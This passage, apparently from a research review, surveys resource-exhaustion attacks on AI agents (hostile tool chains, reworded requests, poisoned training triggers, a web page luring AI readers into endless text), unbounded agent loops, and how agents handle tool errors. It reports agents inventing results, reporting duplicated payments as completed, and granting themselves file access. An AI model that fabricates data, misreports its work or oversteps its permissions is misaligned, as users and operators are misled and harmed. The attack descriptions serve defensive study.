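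The attack still did harm when the agent used scripts, because the agent had to go through the steps, read the responses and reread its growing history each time. Most of the token use therefore shifted from output to input. An agent that can't run code, such as a customer service agent with a few lookup tools, can't use scripts and might behave more like the simulated agents. Nobody seems to have tested this in a full deployment.

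The attack could also be noticed even though the final answer was correct. In one successful Gemini run, it added nine model calls and 56 seconds, which a user could notice while watching a chat window that displays every tool call. In a scheduled overnight job, the same activity would appear only in the logs and usage records, so the attack probably does the most harm in unattended runs.

### Tools that refer the agent to one another

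A single tool whose output keeps prompting the agent to call it again is fairly easy to recognise in a log. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops spread across several tools. The output of an analysis tool might recommend a check, the check's output might recommend an improvement, and the improvement's output might recommend a new analysis. Each tool looks like something a careful developer could have written, and each call is reasonable by itself.

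Lee and colleagues made 14 such tools and installed them alongside ordinary ones. They report that total token use increased by up to 142.4×, and by more on some individual problems. On one programming problem, average use rose from 16,081 tokens to 8.1 million, and the time rose from 52 seconds to 50 minutes. Their host allowed increases this large because its limit was 1,000 turns per session, far more than most short tasks need.

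Longer runs often produced worse answers. In a simpler agent, Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and short programming tasks. Token use rose in all 18 combinations of model and test, while accuracy fell in 15 of them, including six where it fell by more than half. MiniMax-M2 used 10.8 times as many tokens on the science questions and lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. GLM-4.7 used 14.6 times as many on the programming tasks, and its accuracy fell from 41% to 9%. Whether a prolonged run still ends in the right answer depends a good deal on the model and the task. A sudden drop in accuracy may be the first sign of an attack meant to raise costs.

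Lee and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce another round of it. This did not reliably prevent the loops. The extra resource use came from the pattern of calls, and an agent can keep looping while writing very little at each step.

### Attacks that begin with the user's request

Li and Wang (ICML 2026) showed in *Sponge Tool Attack* that an attacker can make an agent take more steps without using malicious tools, by rewriting the user's question while keeping nearly the same meaning. Across six models, the attack added between about 0.9 and 3.6 tool calls per task on average. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in the eight combinations of model and agent software for which they report it.

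A few extra calls can matter if each one is a paid search or runs another model. The effect is still modest compared with the others, and it seems to replicate only partly with newer models. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5 and found increases of less than 2×. In one of the tasks, Sonnet 5 made no extra calls.

Yu and colleagues' own attack combines a request with a tool. The victim is a company that sells access to an agent by subscription and lets customers add tools, so a customer can run up costs that the company has to pay. The customer asks the agent to confirm that a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished, and supplies a tool that truthfully reports the state of that process. If new updates keep arriving, the process never finishes, and the agent may keep checking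 long after it has done the useful work.

The tool and the special request each had little effect alone. In a test where the host allowed 40 turns, the agent made four calls with the tool and an ordinary request, seven with the special request and no tool, and 40 with both. Five commercial or open-source scanners, which inspect tools before an operator installs them, flagged none of the 22 hostile tools, and four research detectors flagged between zero and six. This is not surprising, because the tools did what their descriptions stated and the excess came from how often the agent called them.

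One control experiment points to a partial remedy. When the tool tracked only the updates present at the first check, the agent still made too many calls (22), but it stopped by itself even though newer updates were waiting. Developers of legitimate status tools could likewise have them report on a fixed piece of work, so that a busy system doesn't keep an agent waiting forever.

On five sets of business tasks, Sonnet 5's average increase was 4.1×, compared with 19.3× for Qwen3.8-27B, and on several tasks it stopped well before the host's limit. But on another benchmark, AppWorld, it had the worst result in the study, with requests to the simulated applications rising 94×, from 29 to about 2,720. Every attacked run passed the original task checks, though those checks did not cover the added request for confirmation.

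### How far the multiples can be trusted

The headline numbers do not form a ranking, because they count different things.

| Experiment | What the multiple counts | Setting | Highest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server that withholds its result | Output tokens per query | Emulated agent, prepared tool responses | 658× |
| Lee and colleagues | All tokens | Working agents, open-weight models | 142× |
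| Yu and colleagues | Requests to applications | Benchmark tasks, simulated status service | 94× |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | Full OpenClaw installation, commercial models | 16.4× |

Some multiples mainly reflect the host's turn limit. On a task that involved creating a chat channel, Yu and colleagues' attack drove Qwen3.8-27B to 40 calls when the host allowed 40 turns and to 200 when it allowed 200. A higher limit would presumably have produced a larger multiple. Such a result shows that the model did not stop by itself, but the size of the multiple depended on the limit the experimenters chose.

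Repeated runs of the same attack also vary widely. When Zhang and colleagues ran one of their attacks 11 times on Llama 3.3, the standard deviation of the amplification factor was about three times the average. With that much variation, the highest value in a study poorly predicts what an operator will see, and a single run that ends quickly is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The OpenClaw experiment is the best evidence for estimating actual losses because it includes the long instructions, code execution and context handling of a real agent. However, it covers only one host and three models, and the attackers were researchers who controlled the whole installation. The simulations are better evidence of how the attacks work, showing that limits on single calls fail across many models in the way the n · M formula predicts, and that content checks do not stop the attacks that those limits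 miss.

The amounts per run are small in either case, at most about a dollar in the OpenClaw tests, but an extra $0.80 per run comes to about $24,000 a month for an agent that runs 1,000 times a day. Users may never report a problem if the answers remain correct.

An unusually long run isn't proof of an attack. Lee and colleagues excluded some very difficult programming problems from their experiments because the models sometimes entered long loops on them even without a hostile tool.

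## Loops that nobody stops

A run can also continue forever when no tool is malicious and nobody intends it to. The program keeps calling the model while some condition holds, and in some agents nothing guarantees that the condition will ever change.

### When a loop has no limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through the program repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or other agents "without an effective termination condition". The loop itself is normal, because every agent runs in one. A program can contain an exit and still have no effective limit, because the exit may depend on what the model writes or what a tool returns. The model usually stops requesting tool calls once it has an answer, but this is not guaranteed.

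Unlimited loops arise in ordinary ways. A host may prompt the model for a plan in a fixed format, and prompt it again whenever it can't parse the result. The model may decide whether to make another tool call. Two agents, such as a programmer and a reviewer, may hand work back and forth until the reviewer approves it. A tool may start another agent, which can use the same tool to start a third.

A loop that retries without a limit can easily pass testing. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 100,000, so the developer may never see that happen. But failures often have a lasting cause. If a record is corrupted, every attempt to process it fails in the same way, and the loop never ends.

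Common frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, offer limits on the number of turns or steps. Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave these limits out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. A misplaced limit is the hardest of these mistakes to spot. For example, an agent might be limited to 10 turns per attempt, while an evaluator sends its work back whenever the quality is too low. If nothing limits the number of attempts, the run can continue indefinitely.

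A full context stops some of these loops by accident, but very late. An agent that starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 1,000 after each call would fill a million-token context after 998 calls, by which time the model would have processed about 500 million input tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, that costs about $2,000 without caching, or about $105 if the cache works every time. If the host summarises old material, this limit disappears.

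### Searching code for missing limits

Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops in an agent's code without running the agent. It maps which parts of the code can lead to which others, including connections that a framework makes implicitly, such as passing the model's request to the right tool. It then flags circular routes that lead to something costly, such as a model call, or to data that grows with every round, if no firm limit covers the whole route. The language model GPT-5.5 filters out flagged routes that look harmless, and two of the researchers check the rest by hand.

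They applied it to 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that had at least one star and were built with one of eight frameworks. The code analysis found 340 suspected cases, the language model narrowed them to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects.

| What keeps the run going | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| The host retries until an output or result passes a check | 17 | 10 |
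| The model keeps requesting tools | 16 | 11 |
| Agents keep replying to one another | 14 | 13 |
| One step of a workflow sends the work back to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages keep re-entering the agent | 7 | 2 |
| An agent delegates work, or an evaluator returns it | 5 | 4 |

One published example comes from Bisheng, an open-source agent application. Its code calls the model and checks why the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a web search, the code adds the request and a reply to the conversation, then calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model finishes without requesting a tool, presumably after a search or two in most runs. But the code doesn't count the searches or track the time, so the loop continues as long as the model keeps searching, and each round has a longer input than the last.

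Six of IAL-Scan's 74 reports were wrong. In each of the six, the loop was real but had a limit that the analysis did not recognise, such as one in a framework's default settings. IAL-Scan also missed some loops. Hou and colleagues had two general-purpose AI tools search for the same fault in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already flagged a suspected loop, and found seven more cases among the places that only those tools reported. The comparison did not cover the other 6,285 projects, so the number of missed loops could be much higher.

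The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which is best read as a minimum because IAL-Scan finds only loops visible in the code, and Hou and colleagues left out cases where an agent simply makes no progress. However, they confirmed the faults by reading the code, which establishes that no firm limit would stop the loops, but not that any of these agents has ever run out of control.

In the study, the coding agent Codex found fewer loops than IAL-Scan. With a limit of three minutes per project, it found 50 of the 68, raised 90 other alerts, and ran out of time or failed on 75 projects. A newer model with more time might do better. IAL-Scan's language model was also inconsistent, catching 64 and 60 of the 68 loops in two repeat runs with the same settings.

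### Data that builds up in memory and on disk

An agent can also exhaust the computer it runs on, and resource use can build up over many separate runs. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents AgentDoS, a tool that found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. The tool finds the operations in an agent's code that store data, sends the agent requests in plain language, and checks whether the agent stops responding. The attacker is anyone who can use the agent's web page.

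The flaws concern memory and disk space, and how an attacker can exhaust them depends on when the agent releases them. Of 2,025 storage operations that AgentDoS flagged as potentially vulnerable, 77% released the space after one exchange, so an attacker would have to fill it with a single request. Another 14% kept data until the chat session ended, and 9% never deleted it. In the five best-known agents, about 38% of the operations that never deleted their data belonged to tools that download files. The rest kept records for the developers, such as logs.

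Limits on single steps failed, much as limits on single model outputs do. One agent limited the time of each download and the number of turns in a session but never deleted the downloaded files, so the disk could still fill up over many sessions. Another agent kept the full conversation in memory without sending it to the model, so the model's context limit never stopped the growth.

Gradual build-up also makes a crash hard to diagnose. The request that exhausts the memory may be an ordinary one from an innocent user, so an operator should check how usage grew over time, not only the last request in the log.

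Luo and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, have identifiers in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and the folder for each run to 1 GB, and it deletes the folder when the task is complete. Other developers typically added size limits, timeouts and quotas, or checked inputs more strictly. These measures can interfere with legitimate tasks, because an agent that reviews scientific literature may need to download many papers.

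Each agent in the tests had only the minimum hardware it required, often 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. A larger server would last longer, but unlimited growth would eventually fill it too.

All 36 reports were correct, and Luo and colleagues estimate that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the flaws. That estimate seems too high. They checked a random 5% of the operations that AgentDoS had not flagged and found two real flaws. At that rate, the unflagged operations would contain about 40 flaws, so AgentDoS would have missed about as many as it found. This figure is based on only two cases, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

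AgentDoS found no flaws in Bisheng, the application with the unlimited search loop. AgentDoS checks for memory and disk exhaustion, while IAL-Scan checks for unlimited repetition, so a clean result from one tool isn't evidence that an application is free of the problem the other checks for.

### Sixty-three reported overruns

Neither of these studies shows how often agents keep running unchecked in practice. The best public record of actual cases is the catalogue in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which lists 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026. The paper also proposes a remedy based on a programming language's ownership rules.

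Khan found 21 agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either a setting for budgets or token limits or a reported problem with runaway costs. Khan then searched their public issue trackers for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged that a way to limit spending was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and five borderline cases.

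Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 concern costs that the software reported badly or not at all, 13 concern contexts that grew too large, and 11 concern agents that passed work to several others. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries independently reached only moderate agreement with the first on the causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or something else.

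Not every user stated a loss. The largest stated loss, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the total. Some overruns were large in tokens rather than dollars. In one project, a component that only monitored the agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single model call.

Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before at least one user had paid for the overrun.

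The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur, since the same kinds of failure appear in independently developed projects. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects and entries partly for containing such failures. There is also no count of the runs that went normally, so the 63 incidents might come from a hundred thousand runs or from a billion. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects rose too, and Khan doesn't treat the increase as a trend.

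As a check, Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects, chosen without cost-related search terms, and found candidate cases in 12. This suggests that the problem is widespread among popular projects. But only one person classified the cases, many from just the title and first comment, and the number of affected projects doesn't show how often the problem occurs per run.

### A $235 loop and a $50,000 loop

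In one catalogued case, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days. Khan attributes this to a compaction loop, in which the host kept summarising the conversation to make room in the context. This can happen when what remains after a summary still nearly fills the context, or when the next tool response fills it again. Each summary is a paid model call, so the agent can keep spending money while getting little or nothing done.

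A fix for that bug came within two days, but a second Claude Code entry shows the same pattern and refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025. Such a loop can last for days, perhaps partly because the daily bill alone would not look suspicious. A heavy user of a coding agent could easily spend $59 a day on real work.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes a much more expensive case. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it from a news article. An unnamed global financial services company had an agent that resolved discrepancies in its accounting ledger and could read and change the company's billing databases directly.

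In one incident that involved no attacker, an agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the value when it should have stopped or asked a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

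These figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. An agent that waited for each reply before making the next call would struggle to go that fast, so many of the calls probably ran at the same time. The charges grew by more than $800 a minute. A daily spending report would have arrived long after the damage, and even a prompt alert would have helped only if someone was ready to act on it within minutes.

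For comparison, the most expensive run under attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments cost $3.40. An ordinary fault in an agent without effective limits can evidently cost thousands of times more. Churchill's account is third-hand and the company is anonymous, so the details are less certain than those of the catalogued cases, whose original reports are public.

### Loops that an attacker sets off

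An attacker could trigger many of these loops on purpose. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only supply normal inputs, such as documents or support tickets. Where the code has no firm limit, an input that keeps producing errors or further requests could keep the loop running.

*Breaking Agents*, an early study of induced repetition, showed that hostile inputs can make agents repeat actions or perform irrelevant ones, according to a summary by Dong and colleagues. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) later showed that an attacker can plant the attack in the model by tampering with its training data. When a chosen trigger appeared, agents for coding, operating a computer and online shopping fell into an endless loop or repeated their actions. AgentDoS then focused on flaws in the program around the model.

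More recent attacks are designed to leave the user's task intact. The hostile tool chains, for example, still return the right answer in the end. *OTora* made agents produce up to 10 times as many reasoning tokens and slowed them by a similar order of magnitude, while their accuracy stayed close to normal. A user would soon notice an agent that repeats one action forever, but might put up with a slow one.

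At least one attempt of this general kind has been documented outside research. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through an archive of public web pages for text meant to manipulate AI systems. One page was designed to lure AI readers to a second page that never stops sending text. Google suggests the author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts.

Google classed this page among attempts to keep AI agents away from a website, so its author may have seen it as self-defence. Google reported no damage from the page, and a host that limits the time and size of each response would cut the text off. Because Google searched for known phrases and left out most social media, it could have missed other attempts.

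Criminals run up other people's AI bills on a large scale by stealing access to company accounts, which security firms call LLMjacking. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that such attacks have produced more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. The thief gets computing power, whereas someone who sends a stranger's agent into a loop usually gets nothing, unless they charge for the tool calls or want to harm the victim. This difference may partly explain why theft is the more visible crime.

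The small number of reported attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, because if a hostile tool set off a loop, most users would report it as a bug.

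## What agents do when tools time out or return errors

The $50,000 accounting loop began with an ordinary tool error. How an agent should respond to such an error depends on why the tool failed and how long the failure will last, but the error message often omits both.

A loud fault is a tool failure that comes with an explicit error. A timeout usually counts as one, because the host stops waiting and gives the model an error message instead of a result.

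### The choices after an error

If the package lookup tool fails, the agent has roughly six options.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then try again | The service is overloaded or briefly down | The wait is wasted if the failure is permanent |
| Repeat the call at once | The connection dropped, and a repeat does no harm | The agent adds load to a struggling service or performs an action twice |
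| Change the arguments | The error identifies a wrong or missing value | The agent tries endless variations of a call that can't work |
| Use another tool | Another tool has the same information | The other tool has the same fault or less reliable data |
| Report the failure | The agent lacks permission, or nothing else has worked | The agent abandons a task that one retry would have saved |
| Invent a result | Never | The user acts on false information |

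Suppose a package registry is down for ten seconds. An agent that waits and repeats the call will finish the task, so there is no good reason to report failure at once. If the registry instead refuses access because the account lacks permission, repeating the call can't help and only uses more resources. The agent should look for another source it is allowed to use, or tell the user.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats an invented result as the worst outcome because it doesn't warn the user that anything went wrong. If the agent reports the error, the user can at least fix the problem.

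### When the tools fail for good

For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP server and deliberately makes tool calls fail. To get a realistic mix of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. The resulting mix was 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% long delays or no response. A fault could be permanent, transient (affecting one call) or intermittent (coming and going).

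The MCP-Injector study tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector introducing faults. Another language model graded the 1,350 runs. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Yet 93% of the runs with faults still finished, so the agents usually delivered a result, but a much worse one.

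The score is a reasonable guide to how much work is lost when tools fail permanently, but a poor guide to whether the agents responded sensibly. A permanent fault affected every tool the agent had, so retrying or switching tools couldn't help. The grading also penalised some honest responses. One agent said it couldn't reach the map search, offered to try another approach, and scored zero on every measure. Another lost access to its events tool, answered a question about AI conferences from memory, and scored 9.4.

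What the agents did next is more informative. Iannillo and colleagues classified the response to 1,302 faulty calls:

| Framework | Called a different tool | Called the same tool again | Stopped calling tools and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planning loop | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The planning loop makes a new list of tool calls in every round, which encourages switching. The other two frameworks end the run as soon as the model writes a plain answer. Changing frameworks may therefore change how an agent handles errors, even if the model stays the same. LangChain's scores also held up best, but the statistical evidence for that was weak, and the planning loop encountered more faults because it made more calls.

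The agents rarely worked out what kind of failure they faced. In the planning-loop reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the larger model never distinguished permanent errors from temporary ones. It tended to assume that it had formatted the call wrongly, and changed a detail or tried a similar tool. In a LangChain run, the agent wrote that it might lack permission and could stop, but it continued. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 retries. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found such streaks in up to 22.2% of trials.

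These results provide almost no evidence about brief outages, because only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. Permanent faults were far more common because they recurred on every later call, while the other kinds seldom occurred.

### Whether a larger model copes better

The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the smaller one about 20 billion. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Scores overall fell to about 0.40 of their normal level, so with an interval this wide, the larger model could be far more or far less tolerant of faults than the smaller one.

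The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but this difference could be due to chance. It finished slightly fewer without faults too. Of its 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the 50-minute time limit, and a larger model usually runs more slowly on the same computer.

Comparing two models from one family helps isolate the effect of size, because their training is probably similar. But one pair can show at most that a larger model isn't always more tolerant of faults, not that size makes no difference in general. This pair was a weak test even of the narrower claim. The two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 in finished runs), so the larger one had little chance to show greater skill on these tasks. Skill also can't help much when every tool has failed permanently.

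### Brief, random failures

In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had an agent fill gaps in a course timetable while randomly rejecting 10% or 30% of its tool calls, so repeating a rejected call would usually work. Scores fell at 10% and fell further at 30%. They present these results as heatmaps and give no overall figure for the drop. They tested only one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on one kind of task.

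Even a 10% failure rate affects nearly every long run, since the chance of making 100 calls without a rejection is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But an agent that repeated each rejected call would need only about 11% more calls at a 10% failure rate and 43% more at 30%. The model averaged 156 steps per task in the main tests, against a limit of 600, so it had room for the repeats. The lower scores suggest that it often did something else after a rejection, unless the rejected calls used up the benchmark's separate query limit.

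### The same error, delivered differently

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that many models fail to make the obvious retry, and that where the error appears in the conversation has a large effect. They ran open models on software that always produces the same output for the same input, and compared different ways of delivering the same error at the same point in a conversation. Any change in the model's next action therefore came from how the error was delivered.

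Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. The correct action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call after an error that named a bad value, and stop and tell the user after a permanent error. When the error appeared in the tool response, as it normally does, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the error appeared in a note among the user's messages instead, the same five models handled temporary and correctable errors properly almost every time.

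A second study compared five forms of delivery across 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The note and the guidance had identical wording in the last three forms.

| Form | Failed call stays in the history | What the host adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Nothing |
| Guidance in place | Yes | One sentence of guidance at the end of the tool response |
| Replaced | No | A note with guidance, at the end of the earlier user message |
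| New message | Yes | A note with guidance, in a new user message after the failure |
| Replaced, new message | No | A note with guidance, in a new user message |

Removing the failed call from the history made Llama models much less likely to stop correctly after a permanent error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the history unchanged, in 2% with the failed call replaced, and in 100% with the failed call kept and a new message added. Stronger wording didn't help. When the failed call was missing, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool again in all 60 cases despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again".

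For the other models, replacing the failed call worked about as well on average as adding a new message. Keeping the failed call and adding a message is therefore the safest of the five forms, though not the best for every model. At 30 points taken from real coding sessions, this form raised the share of correct actions from about 21% to 56% for one model and from 23% to 58% for another.

Woo and colleagues then built this form into software that had to recognise the errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, the software raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark. They also tested a coding agent in 12 runs where a data service refused access. Without the software, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of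 invented results in five. With it, the agent reported the problem every time and invented no results. The sample is small, but inventing data is a serious enough failure to justify a larger test.

The models received explicit guidance on what to do, so these experiments mostly show that models follow good advice, not that they can diagnose errors. The strongest current models may need less help. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) made a request fail before it had any effect, and recent models still completed 99% of the tasks.

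### Writing better error messages

The tool's developer writes the error message and the host decides how to present it, so both can improve the agent's response. A useful message states whether the failure is temporary, what the agent should change, and whether the requested action may already have happened. Instead of "request failed", the package lookup tool could return "The registry is temporarily unavailable and the lookup did not run. Try again in 30 seconds." For a refusal, it could return "This account cannot read private packages. Retrying will not help." Many tools omit this information. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which the structured fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never included a cause or a remedy.

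Accurate information about the fault may matter more than where the message appears. Woo and colleagues' software gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program with exact information about the type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the tool response, where guidance had generally been less effective.

If a permanent error is labelled as temporary, the agent may retry pointlessly. A hostile tool could deliberately mislabel its errors to prolong a run, so the host still needs a limit on retries. Copying a tool's error text into a user message also gives that text more authority, which an attacker could exploit to inject instructions. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. A cautious host could write the note itself from a known error code and leave the tool's error text in the tool response.

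### When a timed-out payment may have gone through

Advice to retry is dangerous when the call has side effects. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $100 and the request times out. The agent gets the same timeout whether the request never ran, is still in progress, or went through without the confirmation reaching the agent.

Looking up recent charges helps only if the lookup is up to date. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what can happen when the lookup finds nothing. Applied to the payment, the number of charges would be:

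| The agent's next action | The request never ran | It is still in progress | It went through but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the payment again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports success | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, resending the payment gives the right result only by luck. Liu and colleagues therefore score whether the evidence justified a retry separately from the retry's outcome.

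Li measured how often agents duplicate such actions when told to perform each one exactly once, using simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and other work. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Greater capability therefore helps with some faults, which the comparison of two gpt-oss models could not show. The host can also run the check itself, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

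When the request was still in progress, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In those runs, the model checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, so a customer might discover the second charge before the operator did.

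Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. If a request never ran, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the task, perhaps after ten minutes. If the original request is instead slow and takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent has the same evidence at ten minutes and resends it then too, so the request can run twice. A known maximum delay avoids this, as does a service that can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

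Agents duplicated 13% of actions that timed out when they had no way to check whether the first attempt had worked, compared with about 30% when they could look it up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a person for help, whereas a lookup could miss a request that went through late and lead them to repeat it. Reporting the outcome as unknown therefore seems the best default after a payment times out, unless the service can recognise repeated requests.

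### Slow tools and elapsed time

A slow tool that eventually succeeds may never produce an error. In a simple agent, the host doesn't call the model while it waits for a tool, so the model can't react during the delay. Afterwards, the model may have no sign that the call was slow. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model receives tokens and has no direct measure of elapsed time.

Agents can estimate time well if the host records it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long their own finished runs had taken. With timestamps and tool durations in the record, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without them, the typical factor was 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

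Agents can have information about elapsed time and still fail to act on it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignored the time that had passed between messages when deciding whether to call a tool. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, adding timestamps did not fully fix this.

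Unlike those two experiments, *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) slowed the tools, adding delays of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action in text adventure games with a fixed time limit. With 50-second delays, a ten-minute limit allows at most 12 actions. Smaller models sometimes did best when the tools were fast, because they could fit in more attempts, while the largest model did best when the tools were slow. An operator with slow tools may therefore get more from a stronger model, even if that model takes longer to write each call. However, Ma and colleagues had trained these models on timed examples and kept the delays predictable, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary agent would notice a tool that suddenly slows down.

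MCP-Injector included unexpected 30-second delays, but they made up only 1.5% of the fault mix, and Iannillo and colleagues report no separate result for them. There is still little data on whether agents would abandon a slow tool for a faster one. The question matters because the tools that take up the most time are not always the ones that fail most often (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, 2026), so an operator who tracks only errors could miss the main source of delay.

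## What agents do with partial or corrupted data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford describe an agent that had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half of the rows and gave no error. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750. They point out that the answer looks like a success to whoever receives it.

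A quiet fault is a tool failure in which the response looks normal but is incomplete or wrong. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. In the revenue example, the agent's arithmetic was correct, but it treated half of the table as the whole.

### Which faults lead to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server so they could compare every answer with the true one. Four models attempted 30 tasks while a chosen tool failed in one of nine ways. Each task had another way to reach the answer. The table shows how the 2,100 runs with faults ended. An honest failure is a run in which the agent reported that it couldn't get the data, or gave no result.

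| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek-V4's.

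The kind of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to more fabrication than any other fault in every model, including DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The true risk is probably higher than 38%, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the response had only one row.

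Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. Their figures support this only weakly, since the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%. The choice of model still matters, and most of the variation came from something else.

Agents rarely recovered after a denied permission, partly because the test rules did not allow them to change file permissions. Without that rule, DeepSeek-V4 recovered in 81.9% of these runs instead of 9.7%. Outside a test environment, an agent that grants itself access could be a worse problem than an unfinished task.

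### Why agents accept partial data

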